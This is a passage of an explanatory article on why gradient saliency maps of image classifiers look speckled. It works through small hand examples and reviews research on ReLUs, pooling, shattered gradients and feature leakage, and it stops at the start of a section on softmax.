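# Pixel-level gradient saliency maps: why they are noisy and how to judge which pixels matter

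## What does a gradient saliency map show?

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive an image classifier is to each pixel in an image. The map has the same height and width as the image, and the shade of each point shows how strongly a tiny change to that pixel would affect the classifier's score for a chosen class, such as "gazelle". People compute these maps to find out what a classifier relies on, for example whether a network that recognises cars depends on the car body or on the road underneath.

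The maps are quick to compute but hard to interpret. Raw maps are speckled, with bright and dark pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Whether bright means important and dark means irrelevant depends on what quantity the map contains and how the display software transformed it.

### The classifier and its score

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes in all these numbers and returns a score for each class. The score for class c on image x, also called the logit, is written S_c(x), and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), one of the founding papers on gradient maps, used a network with 1,000 classes, trained on 1.2 million labelled images.

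Most such classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole chain as one formula:

S(x) = W_m φ( W_{m−1} φ( … φ(W_1 x + b_1) … ) + b_{m−1} ) + b_m

Each W is a table of weights, and each b is a list of constants called biases. Training sets both. A layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds the biases and applies the activation function φ. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without an activation function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. A network with ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that for any fixed pattern of ReLUs "on" and "off", the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, but the weights change whenever a ReLU switches.

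Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities in a final step called softmax, which divides exp(S_c) by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Gradient maps normally use the gradient of the score instead of the probability. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score when synthesising typical images of a class because a class's probability can be raised merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. The probability therefore mixes evidence about "gazelle" with evidence about everything else. Its gradient also almost vanishes when a prediction is very confident, because the slope of a softmax probability P with respect to its own score is P(1 − P), which is about 0.001 at P = 0.999.

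### The gradient, by hand

The raw gradient map, also called the vanilla gradient, is the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel value. In the notation of Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*:

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

The gradient could be approximated by changing one input value at a time and rerunning the network. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), raising the red value of one pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. Repeating this for every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take over 150,000 runs. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one forward pass and one backward pass. It starts at the score and works back layer by layer, multiplying derivatives as it goes.

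A network small enough for pencil and paper shows the whole procedure. Take a grey image of three pixels with brightness x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.3 and x3 = 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The network has a single ReLU:

z = 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3 − 0.1
S = 3 · max(0, z)

On the forward pass, z = 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.2, so S = 3.6. On the backward pass, the score changes three times as fast as the ReLU's output, and the ReLU's slope is 1 because z is positive. The sum z changes by 2, −1 and 0.5 per unit of x1, x2 and x3. Multiplying these slopes gives the raw gradient map, (3·1·2, 3·1·(−1), 3·1·0.5) = (6, −3, 1.5). As a check, moving x1 from 0.60 to 0.61 raises z to 1.22 and the score to 3.66, a rise of 0.06, which is 6 times 0.01.

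For another image, (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), z = −0.3, so the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, and so are all three derivatives. The map is blank, even though raising x1 from 0.1 to 0.3 would switch the ReLU on and produce a score of 0.3. The map doesn't show this because derivatives measure only the effect of very small changes to the image.

Real networks have many ReLUs, and each one either passes or blocks the gradient during backpropagation. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, four units hold the values 1, 0, −1 and −10 before their ReLUs, and the gradients 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from the layer above. Only the 0.4 gets through, because only the first unit's value is positive. A pixel affects the score through many paths. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*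 that the pixel's derivative is a sum over all these paths, each contributing the product of its weights and activation slopes. ReLU slopes are 0 or 1, so the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weight products along the paths where every ReLU is active for that image.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score changes when a pixel changes a little. People looking at a heatmap usually want to know how much of the score is due to that pixel, a different quantity called the pixel's contribution.

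The simplest possible score shows the difference:

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2

For a linear model with weights w1 and w2, the gradient is (w1, w2) for every image, but the pixels' contributions, w1·x1 and w2·x2, depend on the image. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, which is what the person needs to know to decide where to put the next euro. If they have put 50,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 52,500 euros of the final capital and the second for 10,000, so the investment with the smaller gradient contributes more.

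Measuring a feature's contribution requires a baseline, a value that represents the feature being absent. In the linear example the baseline is zero, which for an image usually means all black. Computing the gradient requires no baseline, which is an advantage because nobody has to decide what value represents an absent pixel.

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value is the obvious way to carry the linear recipe over to a network. For the three-pixel network it gives:

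| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| x2 | 0.3 | −3 | −0.9 |
| x3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The second pixel has twice the sensitivity of the third, in absolute terms, but the third has the larger product. The products add up to 3.9, while the score is 3.6. The difference comes from the bias of −0.1, which is multiplied by three and doesn't belong to any pixel. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the products add up exactly to the score in ReLU networks without biases. Most real networks have biases, so in those networks gradient times value only approximates each pixel's contribution.

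The same tutorial illustrates the distinction with a car detector. Sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?", while contribution concerns what makes it a car in the first place. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) likewise describes a sensitivity heatmap as marking the pixels to change to make the image look more, or less, like the class to the model. Papers also differ in what they mean by "saliency". Simonyan and colleagues used it for the size of the gradient. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on text models, reserves it for contribution and contrasts it with sensitivity. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* uses it for the input value itself. The name "saliency map" therefore doesn't identify which quantity a map shows.

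### From gradient to picture

For a colour image, the gradient has three signed numbers per pixel, with no natural upper limit, while a saliency map shows each pixel as one shade between black and white. Converting the gradient into a map takes four steps, and software packages differ on nearly all of them.

The derivatives for the three colour channels have to be combined into one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Mucsányi and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as summing the absolute values. Captum, an open-source library from Meta, adds the signed derivatives and then, by default, takes the absolute value of the sum. Suppose the derivatives at some pixel are 0.6 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.1 for blue. The first rule gives 0.6 and the second gives 1.2. Captum's rule gives zero, so the pixel looks irrelevant even though the score is sensitive to its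 colour.

The sign of the derivative shows whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score. Smilkov and colleagues found that whether to keep the sign depends on the dataset. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is always white, so a positive gradient is a positive signal for the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because the sign depends on the object's surroundings. A white ball on a dark background produces a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. This explanation fits the fact that a photographed object's label rarely depends on its colour or lighting. However, Ancona and colleagues point out that dropping the sign makes evidence for the class indistinguishable from evidence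 against it.

The third step is to cap the extreme values, because in most gradients a few pixels have derivatives far above the rest. Suppose a typical pixel has the value 0.02, 99% of pixels lie below 0.05, and the largest value is 1. If white stands for 1 on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, the typical pixel gets level 5, which looks black, as do nearly all the others. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile, which is 0.05 here, and this raises the typical pixel to level 102. They report that without the cap a map may come out almost entirely black. The overall brightness of a published map therefore depends largely on this choice and is a poor measure of how sensitive the network is.

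Captum instead sets its cap by share of the total value, not by number of pixels. It sorts the values and shows the largest ones, which together make up 2% of the total, at full strength. If a single pixel holds more than 2% by itself, it is not capped and sets the scale for the whole picture.

The last step is to scale the values for display. The formula that Mucsányi and colleagues give for SmoothGrad subtracts the map's smallest value from each pixel's value, then divides by the difference between the 99th percentile and that smallest value. This makes the weakest pixel black and the strongest 1% white. In the three-pixel network, simple minimum-to-maximum scaling turns absolute gradients of 6, 3 and 1.5 into grey levels of 255, 85 and 0. The third pixel is black even though its derivative is 1.5, which is one of several ways the display can hide a pixel that matters. Whether strong pixels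 look bright also depends on the colour scheme. Captum's default colours run from near-white for weak pixels to dark blue for strong ones, the reverse of the usual grey map.

### What the first authors hoped for

Using gradients to explain single decisions predates the deep image networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of the class probability, and hoped it would show how to alter an input to change its label. They tested it on a classifier that separated handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The classifier produced labels without probabilities, so they differentiated a smooth approximation of it, which disagreed with the original on 2% of the test digits. For several twos, the vector highlighted the strokes needed to make an eight, and moving the image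 along the vector added those strokes. Some eights, however, never reached the label "two" when moved along their vectors.

Their chemical test was more convincing. The model predicted whether a compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. Chemists had established these effects independently, which is rarely possible with photographs. The inputs also suited the method, since adding one more chemical group is a meaningful change to a molecule. For images, Mucsányi and colleagues object that the gradient is the correct answer to an oddly artificial question, because making one pixel slightly brighter is hardly a meaningful change to a photograph of a dog.

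Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks in 2013. They argued that near a given image, the score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights, and they expected the pixels with large weights to lie on the object. They tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their entry missed on 46.4% of the test images, with five guesses allowed per image. The winner missed on 29.9%, but its system had learned from object locations, while their network had learned only from image labels. So large gradients do tend to fall on the object. But the result doesn't support claims about single pixels. Because they expected the map to catch only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a colour-based segmentation program to grow a region outward from the strongest 5% of pixels. The maps they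 printed were also averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

Later authors were less positive about the raw maps. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues wrote that the maps matched the regions a person would pick out only roughly ("rough at best"), and gave a gazelle's noisy map as an example. *Saliency Maps* applies the method to VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. For a photograph of a dog sitting with a book, the map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. The paper found little it could interpret in the maps for a bowl of soup and for an octopus that the network misclassified as an eel.

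## Why do raw gradient maps look speckled?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the speckle in raw gradient maps, and some have much better support than others. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argued that many methods for improving the maps were based on explanations nobody had rigorously verified. Later work has tested some of these explanations, mostly on a few networks.

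Four mechanisms could explain the speckle in raw gradient maps. The derivative of the class score may change abruptly between nearly identical images. Taking a derivative exaggerates fine-scale variation in any function. Strided filters and pooling layers leave grid patterns in the gradient. Signals from irrelevant parts of an image may also pass through the network's ReLUs and grow as backpropagation carries them to the pixels. All four can operate in the same network, so evidence for one isn't evidence against another.

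### Derivatives that fluctuate at small scales

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that the derivative of the class score fluctuates sharply with very small changes to the image. Training adjusts a network to give good scores on its training images, and they saw no reason why the usual methods should also make the derivative vary smoothly. ReLUs make this worse because the slope can change abruptly when one switches on or off.

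A function can follow a smooth trend closely and still have a slope that says little about the trend. Let t be the brightness of one pixel, and let the pixel's effect on the score be

f(t) = t + z(t)

where z is a triangular wave that zigzags between −0.01 and 0.01 and repeats every 0.01. The function f never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line t, so on a graph from 0 to 1 it would look like that line drawn with a slightly thick pen. But in each period the wave has to climb from −0.01 to 0.01 in half the distance, 0.005, and then fall back over the other half. Its slope is therefore 0.02/0.005 = 4 on the way up and −4 on the way down. Adding the slope of the line, which is 1, gives f a slope that alternates between 5 and −3.

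Suppose that the score is the sum of f over all the pixels, and that two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.501 and 0.505, a difference of about one grey level out of 256. If the wave starts at zero and rises, f is rising at the first pixel, with a derivative of 5, and falling at the second, with a derivative of −3. Yet f is 0.505 for both, so they add the same amount to the score. Raising either pixel from black to white would also have the same effect, an increase of 1. The raw gradient map would still show the two pixels in clearly different shades, and across an area of nearly uniform brightness it would show grain that matches nothing visible in the photograph.

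Smilkov and colleagues checked whether a real classifier behaves like this. They added one sample of faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. A person can't tell the original from the noisy copy, and the network classified every image along the path correctly. For a single pixel, they plotted the derivatives with respect to its red, green and blue values, each as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient. They chose this scale to check that the fluctuations were large compared with the largest derivatives in the map. All three derivatives changed considerably along the path.

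The published plot is direct evidence that derivatives can fluctuate between images that look the same, but it covers only one pixel, one photograph and one direction. The paper calls its case a "plausibility argument" and allows that averaging over noisy copies might make maps clearer for some other reason, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

### Shattered gradients

A theoretical result from the same year explains how depth could produce such fluctuations. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied why very deep networks are hard to train without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They began with a toy network that had one input, one output, random weights and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

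With a single hidden layer, the derivative drifted gradually from each input to the next, like a random walk, because it is a sum of the weights of the active ReLUs, and moving along the line switches them one at a time. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, in which a value gives no information about its neighbours. In a deep network, a ReLU that switches in an early layer opens or closes every path through that ReLU. The derivative of a 50-layer network with skip connections fell between these two patterns.

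The proof compares the active paths that make up the gradient for two different images. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the ReLUs in each layer are active for any given image and that a quarter are active for both images of a pair. A ReLU that is active for the first image then has a 1/2 chance of being active for the second, so a path through L layers that is active for the first image has a 1/2^L chance of being active for the second. Before training, the weights are random and different paths have unrelated weight products, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. Their correlation is 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

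Skip connections slow this decay because they give the gradient a route around each ReLU that is as strong as the route through it. Both images always share the route around the ReLU, and they share the route through it half of the time. The shared part is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4 per layer instead of 1/2, so the correlation after ten layers is about 0.06. In networks with skip connections, called residual networks, batch normalisation slows the decay further, to roughly 1/√L for L layers, by rescaling the signals in each layer to a common mean and spread. For a residual network of 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's own output is scaled down to a tenth before the skip connection adds it to the input.

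Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For networks of 2 to 50 layers, they took the gradients for 256 images at a time and measured how closely each set resembled pure noise. The resemblance grew much faster with depth in networks without skip connections than in those with them.

The result supports Smilkov and colleagues' conjecture only indirectly. The analysis applies to untrained networks, whereas saliency maps normally come from trained ones, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The assumption about shared ReLUs also fits two unrelated photographs better than two copies of one photograph that differ by invisible noise, because near-copies will activate mostly the same ReLUs. Finally, the correlations compare gradients for different inputs, while speckle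 is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one image's map.

### Why taking a derivative favours fine detail

In the triangular-wave example, a ripple of only 0.01 overwhelmed a trend that ran from 0 to 1 because differentiation amplifies fast waves more than slow ones. Any reasonably well-behaved function can be written as a sum of waves, and the derivative of sin(ωt) is ω·cos(ωt), so differentiation multiplies each wave's height by its frequency ω. A wave with a hundredth of the height and a hundred times the frequency of another contributes as much to the derivative.

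*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the gradient as a high-pass filter for this reason, meaning that it favours high frequencies. Maps of squared gradients exaggerate high frequencies more, because the power of each component is multiplied by ω². The paper offers this filtering as one reason, alongside others in the literature, why raw maps are usually scattered and noisy.

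The high-pass account is mathematically sound, since the multiplication by ω holds for every differentiable function. But we can't infer from it how much fine-scale variation a trained classifier contains. A perfectly linear score, for example, has none for the derivative to amplify.

The account also concerns a different kind of frequency from the one people see in a map. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour warn that they measure frequency along the values of a pixel, which means how often the score rises and falls as one pixel goes from black to white while the rest of the photograph stays fixed. Speckle is high spatial frequency, which means the map's shades change quickly from one pixel to the next across the image.

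Derivatives can vary with pixel values without varying across the image, and vice versa. If a score depends only on the image's average brightness, through the zigzag function f, its derivative jumps between two values as the image brightens. But in any one image, every pixel has the same derivative, so the map is a uniform grey. A linear score whose weights alternate between 1 and 0 from pixel to pixel has derivatives that never change, yet its map is a checkerboard. Fluctuating derivatives can therefore explain speckle only if something turns variation with pixel values into variation across the image.

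### From pixel values to the picture

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to establish this link with a theorem about the tails of power spectra. A power spectrum records how much of a signal lies at each frequency, and its tail is the part at very high frequencies. According to the theorem, for data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, the tail of the network's spectrum along pixel values is proportional to the tail of the gradient map's spectrum across the image. A network whose score changes abruptly with brightness should therefore have a grainy map.

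The proof first replaces the network with a simpler function. According to neural tangent kernel theory, a very wide network acts approximately as a weighted sum of comparisons between the new image and each training image. The kernel is the function that computes each comparison. Earlier studies found that the kernel of a ReLU network closely resembles exp(−|d|), where d is the difference between the two images. This function has a sharp peak at d = 0, where its slope jumps from 1 to −1.

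The second step is to plot the brightness of both images along a row of pixels. Where the two curves cross, their difference d passes through zero, and the slope of the kernel flips from one pixel to the next. Near the crossing, d changes at a roughly constant rate with position, so a sharp change in the kernel as pixel values vary becomes a sharp change across the image. Additional crossings increase the amount of high-frequency content but don't change how quickly it falls off at higher frequencies.

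A row of five pixels shows the effect. The training image has brightness 0.52 throughout, and the image being explained gets steadily brighter from pixel to pixel. The last row of the table uses a rounded kernel, exp(−d²), for comparison.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Difference d | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
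| Slope, sharp kernel | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 | −0.97 | −0.92 |
| Slope, rounded kernel | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.16 |

With the sharp kernel, the derivative drops from 0.98 to −0.97 between the third and fourth pixels, although their brightness hardly differs. The derivative changes gradually through zero when the kernel is rounded.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The kernel description only approximates real networks, and Mehrpanah and colleagues use its general form instead of the version for convolutional networks. They treat images as continuous and smooth across space, which, as they acknowledge, excludes sharp edges. They also assume that the features a network learns from photographs are spatially smooth, and note that nobody has proved this. The proof covers a single training image, whose curve must cross that of the explained image at least once. Even then, the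 theorem only describes how fast the tail decays and doesn't predict how much speckle a particular map will have, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

### Smoothing the ReLU

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the link by training networks that were identical except for the sharpness of their activation function. They replaced the ReLU with SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βx))

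This function looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. With β = 0.9, its slope rises from 0.29 at x = −1 to 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.71 at x = 1. Larger values of β sharpen the corner, and the function approaches the ReLU as β goes to infinity.

To measure how speckled a map is, they defined its expected frequency as the average of its spatial frequencies, weighted by the share of power at each. A map with 90% of its power at frequency 10 and 10% at frequency 100 has an expected frequency of 19. Before the calculation, they replaced each gradient value with one based on its rank within the map, so that a few extreme pixels couldn't dominate the result. They averaged the scores over 1,000 images.

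On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, replacing ReLUs with SoftPlus at β = 0.9, which rounds the corner of the activation function, cut the expected frequency of the raw gradient map almost in half, from 0.390 to 0.202 (both scaled by 10^4). In networks trained from ten different random starts on each of four datasets (Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and Imagenette at two image sizes), expected frequency rose with β on average for every dataset. Because only the activation function changed, this is good evidence that the sharp corner of the ReLU causes part of the speckle in such networks.

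However, the networks were small and not very accurate. ReLU networks learn faster than the smoothed versions, so to compare networks of similar ability, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette once a network reached 60% accuracy on held-out images. Without this cap, after about 200 epochs (passes through the data), the sharper activations still produced heavier tails, but the trend was less clear. The smoother networks also ended up less accurate, so choosing a smoother activation to get a cleaner map can mean explaining a less accurate classifier.

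The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Of two networks already trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50, a convolutional network with skip connections, had an expected frequency of 0.263, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, had 0.222. The two networks differ in much more than their activation functions, though the transformer's lower score seems to fit the theory because it uses GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch on Imagenette, the version with ReLUs scored 0.239 and the version with GELUs 0.248, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They concluded that the transformer's design mattered more than its activation function, and suggested that its kernel may differ from the one their proof assumes.

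Mehrpanah and colleagues' other comparisons fit poorly with the shattered-gradients result. Depth made little difference to the spectrum of the map. Batch normalisation generally made the high-frequency tail much heavier. Skip connections made it slightly heavier, although Balduzzi and colleagues had found that they preserve structure in the gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out this conflict but don't resolve it. The findings may be compatible, since Balduzzi's group mainly compared gradients across inputs in untrained networks and Mehrpanah's compared neighbouring pixels in the maps of trained ones. Either way, shattering is a weak explanation for speckle in the maps people use.

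### Grids from striding and pooling

Some of the speckle comes from how convolutional networks shrink an image. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across its input and computes one output at each position. The stride is the distance between neighboring positions. With a stride of 2, the output is half as wide and half as high as the input.

Consider a row of pixels and a filter of width 3 with a stride of 2. The filter covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall into two windows each, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall into only one. The same thing happens vertically, and the two counts multiply. Away from the border, the number of windows that cover each pixel is:

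| | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

On the backward pass, each output sends its gradient to every pixel in its window, multiplied by the filter's weight at that position. A pixel's gradient is the sum of these contributions. If all the weights and output gradients are 1, the gradient map is the same as this table. Some pixels appear four times as sensitive as their diagonal neighbours because of their position on the grid, whatever the photograph shows.

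The weights can strengthen or weaken the pattern. In a single row, filter weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would cancel it when the arriving gradients are equal, because a pixel in two windows would receive 0.5 + 0.5 and a pixel in one window would receive 1. But training doesn't optimize for this balance. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border falls into three windows, so this unevenness disappears.

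Pooling layers also shrink the image by summarising each small window in one number. Average pooling spreads the returning gradient evenly over the window, while max pooling sends all of it to the pixel with the largest value. If a gradient of 4 arrives at a two-by-two window, average pooling gives each pixel 1, and max pooling gives the largest pixel 4 and the others 0.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced these patterns through real networks. They followed the gradient from the score back to the pixels and measured the share of its power at high spatial frequencies at each layer. In a ResNet-50, this share jumped at every max-pooling step and stayed roughly stable until the next one, and a checkerboard was visible in the gradient after these steps. In VGG-16, the share also jumped at max pooling, but the convolutions between the jumps smoothed the gradient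 somewhat.

They then changed the networks to find the cause. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights had almost the same profile as the trained one, so the network can't have learned this part of the grain from photographs. That result alone doesn't single out pooling, because an untrained network also has shattered gradients. However, replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high-frequency share in both architectures, which does single it out. Some high-frequency content remained in the ResNet, and they suspect striding is responsible. In VGG-16, max pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant difference.

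Of the four mechanisms, this one has the most direct support for convolutional networks, because Muzellec and colleagues changed the suspected parts of the network and the grain changed too. The ReLU's sharp corner has a separate effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the architecture fixed when they smoothed the ReLU, so differences in striding or pooling can't explain the drop from 0.390 to 0.202.

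Grid artefacts matter less in vision transformers. Muzellec and colleagues built a filter that removes high spatial frequencies from the gradient. They tested the resulting maps by deleting or inserting pixels in the order each map ranked them and measuring how the prediction changed. The filter improved the maps of convolutional networks more than those of a transformer, which they attribute to the transformer's smoother gradients and its lack of max pooling and striding. This type of transformer divides the image into patches that don't overlap, so no pixel is counted twice. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that a different phenomenon may be at work in transformers, and call for further study of components such as attention and normalisation layers.

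### Irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs

Kim and colleagues propose that the noise also arises because ordinary networks don't filter out features irrelevant to their decision on the forward pass. In their account, irrelevant features, such as the texture of the grass behind a dog, produce positive values that pass through the ReLUs and leave paths open for the gradient to return along. If the network switched these features off, no path from the grass would stay open and that part of the map would be black.

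This explains why the background can have a non-zero gradient, but not why it can look as bright as the object. Kim and colleagues propose that noise accumulates during backpropagation. They plotted the gradient at successive layers of Inception v4, an ImageNet classifier. In the layers near the output, irrelevant regions such as a plain background had relatively small gradients. These gradients grew closer to the pixels and were large in the finished map. Kim and colleagues attribute the growth to the repeated multiplication in backpropagation, which can make a small value increase exponentially from layer to layer.

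Multiplication alone doesn't complete the explanation, because it also applies to the object's gradient. If every layer multiplied both gradients by the same factor, a background gradient that started at a tenth of the object's would still be a tenth of it at the pixels. To match the object's gradient after ten layers, the background's would have to grow about 26% more at each layer. Kim and colleagues give no reason why it should. Their evidence for accumulation is pictures from selected images, and they didn't measure the growth rate. The claim that irrelevant features get through at all is easier to test, and they tested it by training a network on images with a patch of random noise in one corner.

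## Does the model use the speckled pixels?

The speckle may be accurate, meaning that the network's decisions do depend on pixels scattered across the image. Or it may be a by-product of how the network computes its scores and have little to do with the decision. Smilkov and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2017 and saw no way to choose between them in advance. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) still called it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

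Experiments partly support both readings. Classifiers respond to speckled pixels strongly enough that an attacker can exploit the response. But a bright pixel may carry no information about the class, and some of its brightness may be unrelated to the predicted probabilities.

### A corner with no information

In 2019, Kim and colleagues tested whether a network really uses the speckled pixels. They covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10-pixel patch of random values, so the patch carried no information about the class. A small convolutional network trained from scratch on these images still learned the task nearly as well, with a test accuracy of 73.1% compared with 74.6% for the same design trained on untouched images.

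They then examined the gradient inside the patch, using only the inner 8 by 8 pixels because the first layer's filters mix pixels on the patch's edge with their neighbours outside it. The gradient there was nonzero across the test images, and the absolute values of the raw gradient inside the patch added up to a non-trivial amount.

This rules out the claim that every visible pixel in a map is informative. Still, we should expect some gradient in the patch even from a network that classifies well, because the patch never varied in training. Suppose the score includes the term 2·x for a corner pixel x that equals 0.4 in every training image. The term adds 0.8 to every score, exactly as a bias of 0.8 would, so fitting the training images gives no reason to prefer the bias to the weight. But the derivative with respect to x is 2. Convolutional networks also apply the same filters everywhere,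 so a filter that responds to fur in the middle of a photograph also runs over the corner.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues compared the object with its background. They outlined the object in each of 100 correctly classified images, ten per class. They then blocked the network's intermediate features in random order, either those on the object or those on the background, and repeated this 50 times. They measured the effect on the correct class's lead, which is its score minus the highest score among the other nine classes. Blocking object features affected this lead more than blocking background features did. Yet in pictures of the network's intermediate layers, background features seemed to pass through about as often as object features. Kim and colleagues left a proper count to future work.

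The second experiment supports the by-product reading, since the network passes along much that matters little to the outcome. But it compares regions rather than bright and dark pixels, and speckle covers the object too. A less relevant region can also still matter, as water behind a ship is a reasonable clue to what the image shows. Kim and colleagues caution that their results don't mean that all the noise in a map is irrelevant.

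### Marking places where evidence could have been

In photographs, the useful part changes position from image to image, so a fixed uninformative corner is unusual. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST to imitate this variation. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other holds a square with lines through it, which looks the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

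A ResNet-18 and a simpler, fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. Blacking out the uninformative block changed almost none of the predictions. Even so, the raw gradient maps of both networks highlighted the uninformative block as well as the digit.

As a control, Shah and colleagues trained the same model designs on images with the digit always on top. The maps then highlighted the digit and left the other block dark. This suggests that the earlier marks on the uninformative block came from other training images, where a digit was in that position. They call this feature leakage.

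Their simplest case is small enough to check by hand. An image has ten pixels. One of the first five is +1 or −1, its sign gives the class, and the other nine pixels are 0. The score

S = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

classifies every image correctly, with positive scores for one class and negative scores for the other. Take an image with x2 = 1. Its gradient is 1 at each of the first five pixels and 0 at the last five. Only x2 says anything about this image's class, but x4, which is 0, looks just as bright.

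The gradient of a linear score is the same for every image, so it can't single out x2. The gradient of a network with ReLUs could. But Shah and colleagues proved that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes whose gradient is equally large wherever evidence can appear and zero everywhere else, rather than singling out x2. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds this classifier instead of another equally good one, but a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

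The derivative at x4 is correct, because the score would drop from 1 to 0 if x4 fell from 0 to −1. The score is sensitive to x4 because evidence could appear there, but x4 contributes nothing to this particular score, measured from a baseline of zero. BlockMNIST is therefore strong evidence against reading brightness as contribution, but no evidence against reading the map as a record of sensitivity. In photographs, where objects can appear almost anywhere, leakage could brighten whole background regions of the map, but it doesn't explain why neighbouring pixels differ.

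Knowing that a model is sensitive to something missing from an image can be useful. Bacha and George put a red square in the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep but not cows. The network learned to treat the square as a sign of sheep, so it often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one such mistake, they used Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late convolutional layer. The heatmap mostly highlighted the sheep. A map that highlighted the empty corner would have looked like noise, but it would have shown where the real problem was.

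### A part of the score that cannot affect the decision

A bright pixel in the gradient of a single class score doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel could change the outcome. This is because of a property of softmax, which *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) used to question gradient-based attribution as a whole.

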